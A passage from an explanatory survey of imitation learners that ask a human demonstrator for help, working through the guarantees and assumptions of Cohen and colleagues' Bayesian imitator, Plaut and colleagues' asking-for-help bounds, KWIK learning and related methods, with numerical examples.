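Kalai and colleagues also note that the overlap between harmless language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. This is a problem for the Bayesian imitator too. If it writes e-mails word by word and the query probability is 2% at each word, it finishes only 1.8% of 200-word e-mails without asking for help. The rule is better suited to choices among a few options, such as granting or denying a refund.

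### Choosing α

A smaller α admits more models to the top set, so the imitator is more cautious and asks more questions. When α = 1, the top set contains only the highest-ranked model, and the query probability is always zero. Because the weights change only when the clerk replies, the imitator then copies that model forever, however wrong the model is.

For any α above zero, the top set is finite even if the list of models is infinite. The model ranked n-th can have at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n models, so the top set contains at most 1/α models.

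This cap can exclude the clerk's true policy. Suppose a million models have equal weight because they have agreed on every e-mail so far. With α = 0.0001, only 10,000 of them fit in the top set, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which. If the true policy is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, it has a 1% chance of being in the top set. With α below one in a million, the top set includes all the tied models.

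Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the clerk's true policy ever leaves the top set is at most α/w, where w is that policy's prior weight. They therefore recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. But a company that needs an imitator doesn't know the true policy, so it has to estimate w, and there is no general method for doing so.

Bengio and colleagues measured the effect of α in a simulated game with ten slot machines. The game ended in an explosion if a payout was too high, and otherwise after 25 rounds. The player considered 1,024 theories about the payouts, and a guard blocked any machine that was too likely to explode according to at least one theory in the top set. With α close to 1, the guard blocked very little and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the player was safe but won little. At intermediate values,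 the guard did about as well as one that used the theories' average estimate. Their guarantee requires α to be below 1/1,024 times the accepted probability of failure, which is at the cautious end. The guard could not ask for help, so its caution was a greater drawback than it would be for an imitator with a clerk on call.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a simulated travel agency, where an imitator learns to take over from a manager who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the manager decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. The manager chooses at random to provide variety, and each of the 12 pairs of client and feature has its own probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are therefore 3¹² possible policies, or about half a million, and the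 imitator has a model for each.

A client quits for good if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. Leaving out a feature that a client always wants loses that client immediately.

At the first request, all the models are in the top set. Any recommendation that lacks a feature has probability zero under some model, because in that model the client always wants the feature. The imitator can therefore recommend a restaurant without asking only if it has all four features. It does so with probability (1/3)⁴, about 1.2%, and otherwise asks. An imitator that acted on the average would leave out any given feature a third of the time, so it could easily lose a client with its first recommendation.

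The simulation used α = 10⁻¹⁴ and ran for 32,768 steps, with a request on about three steps out of eight. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator referred an average of about 487 requests per run to the manager, or about 4% of them, and no client ever quit.

This setting is cautious, as the published weights from one run show. By step 1,000, the manager had answered 44 requests from the second client, and the best model of this client's preferences was about 260,000 times as likely as the next best. The imitator would still have referred that client's next request to the manager with probability 63%, because many other models remained above the threshold of 10⁻¹⁴.

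The choice of α also explains most of the observed total of 487 answers. When the value is either 1/3 or 2/3, reducing the wrong value's relative weight to 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 140 answers on average, or about 420 for three clients.

The simulation shows that the algorithm can learn from a random demonstrator without restarts and then choose most actions itself, even when some mistakes are permanent. It provides little evidence about rare failures, because with no clients lost in 20 runs, the probability of losing at least one in a run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

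The simulation also leaves out the hardest parts of the problem. The manager's true policy is on the list of models and depends only on which client is asking. Every kind of request appears early and keeps recurring, so the simulation includes nothing like a product launch.

The calculations were also easy, because the weights of half a million models reduce to separate weights for twelve features. Large neural networks have no such shortcut. Bengio and colleagues expect the top set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior weights themselves. One possible substitute is an ensemble, a small group of separately trained models. But if every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake about a new situation, their predictions agree and the imitator does not ask for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is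 a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

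## How strong is the Bayesian imitator's guarantee?

The simulated travel agency lost no clients in 20 runs, but where disasters are rare, the case for the Bayesian imitator has to rest on proofs. Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about it. Roughly, its questions to the clerk become rare, its replies come to match the clerk's, and events that would have been extremely unlikely with the clerk in charge remain unlikely. The theorems don't require an environment that restarts or a cap on losses. But the constants in the bounds are so large that the bounds exclude almost nothing over any realistic number of e-mails.

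### The five theorems

Let θ be the query probability at a given step, w the prior weight of the clerk's true policy, and |A| the number of possible replies. Four of the theorems involve the constant

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

1. Limited querying: the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, without any time limit, is at most s.
2. Truth in the top set: with probability at least 1 − α/w, the clerk's true policy is in the top set at every step.
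3. Convergence: for each possible reply, take the difference between the clerk's probability of sending it and the imitator's probability of sending it without asking, and add up these differences to get the gap at that step. If the truth stays in the top set, the expected sum of the cubed gaps over all steps is at most s/(1 − α/w).
4. KL divergence: under the same condition, the divergence over the first t steps, with the imitator first, is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).
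5. Unlikely events: suppose an event within the first t steps has probability q when the clerk writes everything. Let p be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the truth always in the top set. Then p ≤ t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³, where x = t²s/(27q).

The first theorem allows infinitely many questions. If θ is 1/√n at step n, the cubes of θ add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in its first million e-mails. The theorem does rule out a query probability that stays high. For example, the expected number of steps at which θ is 10% or more is at most 1,000 × s.

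The KL bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step shrinks towards zero, but the total does not shrink. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, someone asked how much data would make the divergence between whole trajectories small. Cohen replied that the bound never approaches zero, however much data there is. The bounds by Foster and colleagues do approach zero, but they apply to a sequence of separate episodes.

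Each theorem would be worth little alone. An imitator that never asks questions satisfies the first, however badly it behaves. The last two hold if the imitator always asks, because the clerk then writes every reply. With a finite list of models, including all of them in the top set makes the second theorem easy to satisfy, but the imitator may then never stop asking. Without the second theorem, the last three could depend on a condition that almost never holds.

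### Fairness

The theorems about KL divergence and unlikely events also assume fairness, which requires that neither the clients' responses nor the clerk's own replies depend on who wrote the earlier replies.

The environment is unfair if the company labels the imitator's e-mails as automated and clients then reply more rudely. The clerk is unfair if he or she becomes careless after too many questions in one morning, or honours a colleague's promises but not the program's. A commenter on Cohen's post pointed out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

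Without fairness, the imitator could send exactly the replies the clerk would have sent and still cause different events. Cohen and colleagues question what imitation would accomplish in such an environment. The first three theorems hold without fairness because they concern only the choice of replies.

### Why the truth usually stays in the top set

The clerk's true policy loses posterior weight whenever the clerk happens to send a reply that other models predicted better. The proof of the second theorem tracks the inverse of this weight to show that such chance losses are limited.

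In the earlier refund example, three models have weights of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The second model's inverse weight is 1/0.39, or about 2.56. It rises to 2.98 if the clerk grants the refund and falls to 1.59 if the clerk refuses. If the second model is the true one, the clerk grants the refund with probability 0.7, so the expected inverse weight after the decision is 0.7 × 2.98 + 0.3 × 1.59 ≈ 2.56, the same as before.

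It is true in general that the inverse weight of the true policy never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, because if the chance were higher, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting for that rise and then selling. The true policy's inverse weight starts at 1/w, and the policy cannot leave the top set until that inverse weight reaches 1/α. This is a rise by a factor of w/α, which has probability at most α/w.

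Bengio and colleagues use an example with two models to show that no better proof can remove this term in general. Suppose the true policy has 1% of the prior weight and sends a certain first reply with probability 9.9%. A rival model has the other 99% of the weight and gives that reply probability 100%. If the clerk sends that reply, the true policy's weight falls just below 0.1%, which drops it from the top set when α = 0.001. The imitator then acts on the rival model alone and asks no more questions, even if the two models later disagree about a request for the client database.

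The argument also holds only if the true policy is on the list of models. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it is missing and the weights never settle. A refund version might have a clerk who grants half of all borderline requests, and only two models, which predict 60% and 40%. At first, the imitator asks the clerk for help on 20% of these requests. The clerk's replies push the weights back and forth at random, and after about 320 replies on average, one model's weight falls below α = 0.001 and that model leaves the top set. The imitator then never asks again and grants either 60% or 40% of these requests.

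### Where the cubes come from

The imitator asks questions when the models in its top set make different predictions, so limiting its questions requires limiting how long plausible models can keep differing. Cohen and colleagues start with a simpler predictor that sees every outcome and averages over its n highest-ranked models. They prove that the expected sum of its squared errors is at most 6/w + 3, however long it runs. They adapted the method from Poland and Hutter's *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005), which studies predictors that use only the highest-ranked model.

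An accurate average can include an inaccurate model, since a model that holds 0.1% of the weight and is off by 0.5 shifts the average by only 0.0005. Limiting the squared error of every model in the top set therefore introduces a factor of 1/α². There can be up to 1/α such models, which contributes another factor of 1/α, and combining the errors on all possible replies contributes a factor of |A|, which gives s.

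If the imitator saw the clerk's reply at every step, s would bound the sum of θ². But it sees the reply only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, so the smaller a disagreement gets, the less often the imitator collects the evidence that would resolve it. On average, a disagreement of size θ therefore contributes only θ × θ² = θ³ to the sum that the proof bounds.

The third theorem then follows. If the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for each reply is at most the clerk's. The clerk's probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator's add up to 1 − θ, so the differences between them add up to exactly θ.

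### From one reply to a whole correspondence

The imitator can send a particular reply in two ways. It can send the reply by itself, with at most the clerk's probability, or it can ask, with probability θ, and the clerk may then send that reply. In total,

probability with the imitator ≤ (1 + θ) × probability with the clerk.

The refund example reaches this limit. If the second model is true, the clerk alone grants 70% of such requests. The imitator grants 70% by itself and asks the clerk about another 20%, and the clerk grants 70% of those. Together they grant 84% of requests, which is 1.2 times the clerk's rate alone.

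Fairness makes the clients' behaviour the same in both cases, so the factors for the individual steps can be multiplied. A whole history of correspondence is at most

(1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) ... (1 + θₜ)

times as likely with the imitator as with the clerk, provided that the truth stays in the top set. This is the kind of limit on ratios that an ideal guarantee would provide. If the query probabilities never added up to more than 5, for example, every disaster would be at most e⁵, or about 150, times as likely.

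The first theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, which is much weaker. It implies only that the expected sum of the probabilities over t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3). The KL bound has the same form because the divergence at each step is at most θ.

Unlikely events raise a further problem. The limit on questions is an average over all histories, but a particular disaster might occur only in histories with an unusually large number of questions. If the disaster has probability p, the sum of the cubes can average as much as s/p in the histories that contain it. The proof therefore arrives at an inequality with p on both sides:

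p ≤ q × exp((t²s/p)^(1/3)).

Solving it for p gives the fifth theorem. As q approaches zero, the bound on p falls roughly as 1/(ln(1/q))³, so when q is extremely small, even squaring it reduces the bound only about eightfold.

### The bounds in numbers

Cohen and colleagues do not put numbers into their bounds, so the figures that follow are worked out from their formulas. Suppose there are two possible replies, the true policy has a prior weight of w = 0.01, and α = 0.001. This is a generous prior, since the company would have to narrow the clerk down to something like a hundred equally plausible policies in advance. Then

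s = 2 × 2,412 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹².

Since θ³ can't exceed 1, an imitator could ask about every one of its first 4.8 trillion e-mails without violating the first theorem. At twenty e-mails a day, that is about 660 million years. The theorem guarantees that the imitator asks about no more than 10% of its e-mails on average only after a thousand times as many e-mails.

Now consider a correspondence of t = 1,000 e-mails. The inequality for unlikely events gives a bound below 1 only if

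q < exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)) ≈ e^(−1.7 million).

This number has more than 700,000 zeros after the decimal point. If a clerk leaks the client database with probability one in a billion, the leak is far too likely for the theorem to apply. If a clerk grants 10% of borderline requests, the probability of granting a thousand in a row is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is also far too high. The theorem guarantees that the imitator causes an event with probability at most one in a million only if q is below about e^(−169 million).

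Even then, p covers only the case in which the truth stays in the top set. The complete guarantee must also include the chance that the truth leaves the set, which can be as high as α/w = 0.1, so the guarantee for the thousand e-mails is never better than 10% unless the company chooses a smaller α.

At this length, multiplying the factors from each step gives a tighter bound than the fifth theorem. No query probability exceeds 1, so each step at most doubles a history's probability, and p ≤ 2ᵗ × q. For the thousand granted refunds, this doubling bound gives p ≤ 10⁻⁶⁹⁸. The fifth theorem can apply to more events than the doubling bound only after about 14 trillion steps. The KL bound is also looser at this length. Over 1,000 e-mails it allows a divergence of about 2.1 million units, while the doubling bound limits it to about 693.

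The doubling bound is still too weak for ordinary rare events. If the clerk has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking the database, the bound reaches 1 after 30 e-mails. Over ten e-mails, it is about one in a million, but a company could get a lower risk by having the clerk write all ten.

### Lowering α

A smaller α makes the truth less likely to leave the top set, but s grows with 1/α³. The table shows the trade-off for two replies, w = 0.01, and 1,000 e-mails. The fifth theorem limits an event only if the event's probability with the clerk in charge is below the value in the last column.

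| α | Chance that the truth leaves, at most | s | Clerk's probability must be below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 10% | 4.8 × 10¹² | e^(−1.7 million) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | e^(−170 million) |
| 10⁻⁸ | One in a million | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | e^(−170 billion) |
| 10⁻¹¹ | One in a billion | 4.8 × 10³⁶ | e^(−170 trillion) |

A smaller prior weight w weakens the guarantee. The second theorem is informative only if α is below w, so s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the list contains all computer programs and the shortest program for the clerk's policy takes 1,000 bits, w is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With α = w/10, s is around 10¹²⁰⁹.

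The slot-machine experiment by Bengio and colleagues gives little reason to think a larger α is safe in practice. When α was large, the most pessimistic theory in the top set overestimated the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this high rate came from the less dangerous machines. For machines with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimates were usually too low.

### Is the proof or the algorithm at fault?

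The theorems give only upper bounds, so the imitator may perform much better than they guarantee, as it did in the travel agency. The imitator there has 17 possible actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴, so s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all 3¹² models start with equal weight. But the actual sum of the cubes could not have averaged much more than 487, the average number of questions per run. The travel agency is an easy case, and the theorem also has to hold in the hardest ones.

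Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and say they reached the bound by a fairly roundabout route. They do not know whether a better rate is possible, with or without additional assumptions. In the discussion of his 2021 post, Cohen considered a much stronger guarantee, under which a catastrophe would be at most 1 + ε times as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator, for a small ε. He thought the algorithm could probably achieve this and was 75% confident that the weaker bound was due to the proof technique.

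One inequality in the proof is clearly loose. When the imitator is certain to ask, the clerk writes the reply, so the true factor for that step is 1, but the inequality allows 2. This matters in the early phase, when the imitator asks about nearly everything. In the travel agency, the query probabilities added up to about 487 per run, so the product of the factors 1 + θ was at least 2⁴⁸⁷, or more than 10¹⁴⁶. A sharper proof would have to account for how little the imitator does by itself during the early phase.

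The dependence on w may be harder to avoid. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* compares an average over all models with a predictor that uses only one model, chosen for its combination of simplicity and fit. The total error of the average is at most of order ln(1/w), while the bound for the single model is of order 1/w and cannot be improved in general. If w is one in a million, ln(1/w) is about 14 and 1/w is a million. Cohen and colleagues consider their imitator closer to the single-model case. Whether hostile hypotheses can force the imitator to ask on the order of 1/w questions is a separate problem.

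A large total error can consist mostly of small errors. Poland and Hutter found that the 1/w bound is sharp even when every model is just a biased coin. In their example, the error at step n is only about 1/n, but it continues for around 2^(1/w) steps, so the total becomes large. In an imitator, that would be much less worrying than a few hundred badly wrong replies.

### Pre-training

The company can also raise w before the imitator starts work. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the clerk write the first N replies and then using the posterior weights as the new prior. How much this helps depends on how the wrong models differ from the true one.

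Suppose there are 100 equally plausible models, one of which is the true policy. If each of the clerk's replies rules out half of the remaining wrong models, the weight of the true policy rises from 1% to more than 50% in seven replies. But if each wrong model errs on a different e-mail, each reply rules out only one, so the true policy's weight is only 2% after 50 replies and reaches 50% after 98.

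Cohen argued in the 2021 discussion that real data should resemble the first case, at least initially. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that began with more weight than the truth should have predicted something else. A commenter accepted that progress would be fast for a while, but replied that a theorem would then have to include this argument, because the result would depend mostly on it. Cohen agreed, and added that the argument might be hard to formalise except as an extra assumption.

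Even pre-training that works well does not make the fifth theorem usable in the example; the proof would also have to give a tighter bound. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the truth still has up to a 10% chance of leaving the top set, and s falls from 4.8 trillion to 960,000. For 1,000 e-mails, the clerk's probability of the event must then be below about e^(−9,900). If w were practically 1 and α were 0.1, the threshold would be about e^(−4,200). The doubling bound, which needs no pre-training, has a threshold of e^(−693).

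### What the theorems establish

Cohen and colleagues presented the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that never restarts, and the first that do not assume a cap on losses. Before their work, it was not clear that a learner could approach a random demonstrator's behaviour in a single unrepeatable trajectory while asking ever fewer questions. They proved that it can, for any countable list of models that includes the true one. The result is important even without a usable number, because it shows that such a guarantee does not require restarts.

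The guarantee is much stronger for events that the clerk would never cause. If q = 0, then p is also zero, whatever s and the number of e-mails are, because the factors multiply q. The imitator's total probability of ever causing such an event is at most α/w, which is one in a billion when w = 0.01 and α = 10⁻¹¹. For these events, the only drawback of a small α is that the imitator asks more questions, possibly a great many. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues knew of no proof of such a property for any other imitator that asks for help.

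This helps only if the probability is exactly zero. A person who would almost certainly never leak the database still has a tiny probability of doing so, perhaps by mistake, so the weaker bounds apply.

The inequality behind these bounds could still be useful during operation, because the imitator calculates its own query probability at each step. A company could keep a running product of the factors 1 + θ and hand all the writing to the clerk when the next factor would take the product above 10, though Cohen and colleagues do not propose this. As long as the truth stays in the top set, no event could then be more than ten times as likely as with the clerk alone. A leak with a one-in-a-billion chance under the clerk would have a probability of at most one in a hundred million, plus α/w.

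The imitator would soon reach this limit. In the travel agency, the first request would use up a factor of almost two, so the manager would have to handle the early requests without the imitator. After that, a limit of ten would last for 1,000 requests only if the query probability averaged about 0.23% or less, and the five theorems give no useful estimate of when it would fall that low.

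## What do other ask-for-help methods guarantee, and what do they assume?

The Bayesian imitator needs a prior that gives the clerk's true policy a reasonable weight, and its bounds get worse quickly as that weight shrinks. Other methods that ask for help replace the prior with a different assumption, and all of them have to deal with irreversible mistakes.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner can find out which action is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. No algorithm does well both in this environment and in the one where the two actions are swapped.

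Most theory avoids the problem of traps by assuming that every error is recoverable, for example because the environment restarts. Some work instead compares the learner with the best policy from wherever the learner has ended up. By that standard, a learner stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad performs perfectly. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

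A company could also give the learner a list of forbidden actions, but someone would have to know all the traps in advance. The remaining option is to let the learner ask someone who knows the way to Heaven.

### Help is not enough by itself

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied what a learner can achieve when it can ask a demonstrator for help. At each of T steps, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The learner's catastrophe regret is the demonstrator's chance of doing so minus its own. The learner never observes the probabilities, just as a company can see whether its client database leaked but not how likely a leak was.

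The goal is for both the total catastrophe regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question to approach zero as T grows. This is impossible without further assumptions. If a learner's share of questions approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the clerk would certainly have avoided.

To see why, suppose each request is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one decision, granting or denying, is always safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The clerk knows the safe decision for every section, and knowing it for one section gives no information about the others.

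A learner that asks 1,000 questions over a million requests leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it can only guess. It makes the wrong decision on about 450,000 requests, and each wrong decision carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all million requests is about one in 77,000.

With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that the learner would get through with a probability of about 88%. The proof therefore lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of requests.

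All the requests are independent draws from one distribution, so there is no distribution shift. The learner fails because the clerk follows thousands of unrelated rules.

### Smooth adversaries

Plaut and colleagues rule out such clerks by restricting the class of policies the clerk might follow. How strictly they restrict it depends on who chooses the situations.

If an adversary can choose each situation freely, their theorem assumes that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. The dimension can be infinite even for very simple classes. Suppose the clerk grants every refund below a fixed limit, which could be any real number. After grants up to €40 and refusals from €60, the adversary requests €50. Whatever the answer, a gap remains, and the adversary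 can request the amount in the middle of it. A learner that has to predict every answer can be wrong every time, however many requests there are. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can still avoid catastrophe for some classes whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an adversary.

A smooth adversary has less control because at each step it picks a distribution over situations instead of a single situation. That distribution can't make any set of situations more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed baseline distribution does. The adversary therefore can't keep placing situations in an ever smaller gap, so a finite VC dimension is enough. Refund limits have a VC dimension of 1.

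The quantity 1/σ does the same job as the cap C on density ratios, and it is equally hard to know in advance.

### Asking when no past answer is close enough

The method combines a default algorithm, which learns to predict the clerk's decisions, with a rule for unfamiliar situations. At each step:

1. The default algorithm proposes an action.
2. The learner looks through the stored situations in which the clerk chose that same action and finds the nearest one.
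3. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold ε, the learner asks the clerk, does what the clerk would do, and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The learner also asks at randomly chosen steps to train the default algorithm.

Suppose the clerk has granted refunds of €20, €35 and €58 and refused one of €62, and the threshold is €5. If the default algorithm proposes granting €60, the learner does so, because the grant of €58 is only €2 away, and the equally close refusal doesn't count. If it proposes granting €90, the learner asks, because the nearest grant is €32 away.

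Granting €60 may well be a mistake. The rule tolerates it because of an assumption called local generalization, which replaces the Bayesian prior as the basis for deciding when to ask. If the learner is in situation s and takes the action that the clerk would take in another situation s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the clerk's by at most

L × (distance between s and s′),

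where L is a fixed constant. A mistake that passes the rule therefore adds at most Lε to the risk.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with X-rays, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know the encoding or L, but it needs exact distances to its past questions. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

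Local generalization is much less plausible for e-mail than for tumour sizes. A request to send the client database to the company's auditor can differ by one letter from a request to send it to a thief who registered a similar address. Most measures of text similarity would put the two requests very close together, but treating them alike would do enormous harm.

The assumption can't simply be dropped either. If any departure from the clerk's action could be fatal, the learner would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with few questions, even with a finite VC dimension and a smooth adversary.

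### The three reductions

The 2025 paper proves its guarantee in three steps, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

The first step starts from a standard algorithm that receives the right answer after every prediction. If the clerk's policy is in a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm makes at most about d log T + 1/σ mistakes. If it instead receives the answer at only k randomly chosen steps, those steps are still a representative sample of all T, so it makes at most about T/k times as many mistakes in total.

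The second step adds the nearest-query rule, which limits the catastrophe regret to at most the number of mistakes times Lε. A smaller threshold ε limits the harm from each mistake but requires more questions, because the stored situations have to cover the whole space. In n dimensions, that takes on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ situations. The bound on questions also includes the number of mistakes, because stored situations can lie close together if the default algorithm errs. When it proposes to refuse, nearby grants don't count under the rule.

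The third step moves from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an environment where every action can have permanent effects. It requires local generalization for what happens next, so that nearby answers lead to similar distributions over the next situation. Imagine the clerk and the learner working side by side with identical clients. Their situations stay the same until one of the learner's mistakes leads somewhere the clerk's action would not have led, and each mistake has at most an Lε chance of doing this. The chance that it ever happens obeys the same bound as the catastrophe regret. Once it does, the learner can lose at most one unit of reward at each of the T steps, so

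reward regret ≤ about T × catastrophe regret.

The same run of the algorithm satisfies the catastrophe bound for every kind of harm that obeys local generalization, because the learner receives no information about the risks and so cannot adapt to them. As with the Bayesian imitator, nobody has to list the possible catastrophes beforehand.

### The rates in numbers

The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the catastrophe regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table lists the values of these formulas without constants or other factors.

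| Dimensions n | Questions in a million steps | Regret factor after a million steps | Steps needed for a factor of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 930,000 | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With ten dimensions and a million e-mails, the learner asks about more than half of the e-mails, and the regret factor is still 0.53. The 2024 paper's version asks roughly 720,000 questions over the same number of e-mails, with nearly the same regret factor.

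The omitted factors loosen both bounds further. The catastrophe bound also contains the factor L(d log T + 1/σ). Even with L, d and σ all equal to 1, this factor is about 102 after 10⁴⁴ steps, so the full bound is about 1 and rules out nothing. The bound on the number of questions also has a term proportional to the n-th power of the largest distance between two situations, so doubling that distance in ten dimensions multiplies the term by 1,024.

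Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest an initial archive could help considerably, since the learner would not have to cover the entire space with questions. An archive would not help with a new product, though, because it would contain no situations near the new ones.

The theorem is an advance in principle. It shows that a learner can get nearly as much reward as its demonstrator while asking for help on an ever smaller share of steps, even when its errors may be irreversible and it never sees the same situation twice. But it assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, an assumption the Bayesian imitator does not need. The learner must also fix the time horizon T in advance to set its threshold, or restart with a larger T whenever it reaches the limit.

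### Never answering when unsure

The stricter "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework requires the learner either to answer accurately or to say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) treat a single wrong answer as a failure of the whole run and require the probability of failure to stay below a chosen δ. An adversary may pick the inputs, so the guarantee holds under any distribution shift, including one the learner causes.

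If the truth is one of finitely many candidates and the answers contain no noise, a simple algorithm works:

1. Keep every candidate that fits all the answers so far.
2. If the remaining candidates all agree on a new input, give their answer.
3. If they disagree, ask, and discard the candidates that were wrong.

Each question eliminates at least one candidate, so the number of questions is at most the number of candidates minus one. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them. With 20 regulars, there are 380 candidate pairs, so the learner can predict every fight after at most 379 questions. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of guests could take about a million questions.

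The ban on mistakes can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the clerk grants a request only if it meets certain conditions, and the learner must work out which of 20 possible conditions matter. A learner that may guess "refuse" whenever it is unsure makes at most 21 mistakes. For a learner that has to be sure, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a worst case of 2ⁿ − 1 examples, where n is the number of possible conditions, because the learner is in effect searching every possible input for a single positive one. With 20 conditions, that is more than a million examples.

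The learner also has to ask many questions when a clerk's replies to the same kind of request vary. Under Li and colleagues' formula, it needs about 26,500 questions to learn, within one percentage point and with 99% confidence, how often the clerk grants a single kind of request. Li and colleagues had no general method for extending their algorithms to noisy answers.

These guarantees also depend on realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among the candidates. If it isn't, the candidates can all agree on a wrong answer, which the learner then gives without asking. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops this assumption and assigns a loss to both errors and abstentions, but its guarantee bounds only regret, so it permits some mistakes.

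### Asking in order to save labels

Some methods ask selectively to save the demonstrator's time. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) assumes that the learner has a simulator of its environment and can ask what the demonstrator would do in any situation it finds in the simulator. The learner needs to choose situations where the answer would be useful. For example, a program learning to ride a bicycle gains nothing by asking what to do once a fall is unavoidable.

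The algorithm RAIL runs for H rounds, where H is the horizon. In each round, it runs the current policy in the simulator to collect situations, then passes them to an active learner, which requests labels for only some of them. One such learner requests a label only when two policies that fit all earlier labels disagree, as in KWIK. Here, the situations in each round come from a fixed distribution, so in favourable cases the learner soon stops finding any worth asking about.

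In those cases, RAIL needs on the order of H log(H³/ε) labels for a regret of ε, compared with H³/ε for learning from full demonstrations. With H = 100 and ε = 1, that is about 1,400 labels instead of a million. However, the million comes from the older quadratic analysis of behaviour cloning. The newer bound by Foster and colleagues would reduce it to about 10,000 if we leave out the same factors. In unfavourable cases, RAIL can need more labels than learning from full demonstrations does.

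This guarantee covers average performance after training. The policy no longer asks for help by then, so it has no protection against situations the simulator did not produce.

In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues let the learner keep asking for help while it works, and they allow for a noisy demonstrator. The margin is the lead of the most probable action over the runner-up. The learner asks for help when some model that fits the past answers well differs enough from its current model to overturn this lead.

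The number of questions depends on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs where, at each step, some model nearly matches the truth on all earlier inputs but clearly differs from it on the next. For linear models with d parameters, it is of order d. For a finite class, it is at most the number of models minus one. Sekhari and colleagues prove that dependence on some quantity of this kind is unavoidable.

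Suppose the clerk's favourite reply always leads by more than 20 percentage points, the model is linear with ten parameters, and there are a million requests. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas for single decisions give about 35,000 questions and 700 excess errors. These figures are far more practical than those for the nearest-query rule, but the guarantee does not limit how bad each error is, so the learner would still meet its bound if one of the 700 leaked the database.

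The standard of comparison also differs from the Bayesian imitator's. Sekhari and colleagues compare the learner with a policy that always takes the demonstrator's most probable action. If a clerk grants 60% of borderline refunds, a learner that matches that policy grants all of them.

### Trying to do better than the demonstrator

Two further methods use the demonstrator for safety but pursue reward for themselves.

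Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the demonstrator's habits. From time to time, it draws one at random according to the hypotheses' current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very low. It takes an action only if every remaining hypothesis gives the demonstrator some chance of taking that action, and otherwise delegates the decision.

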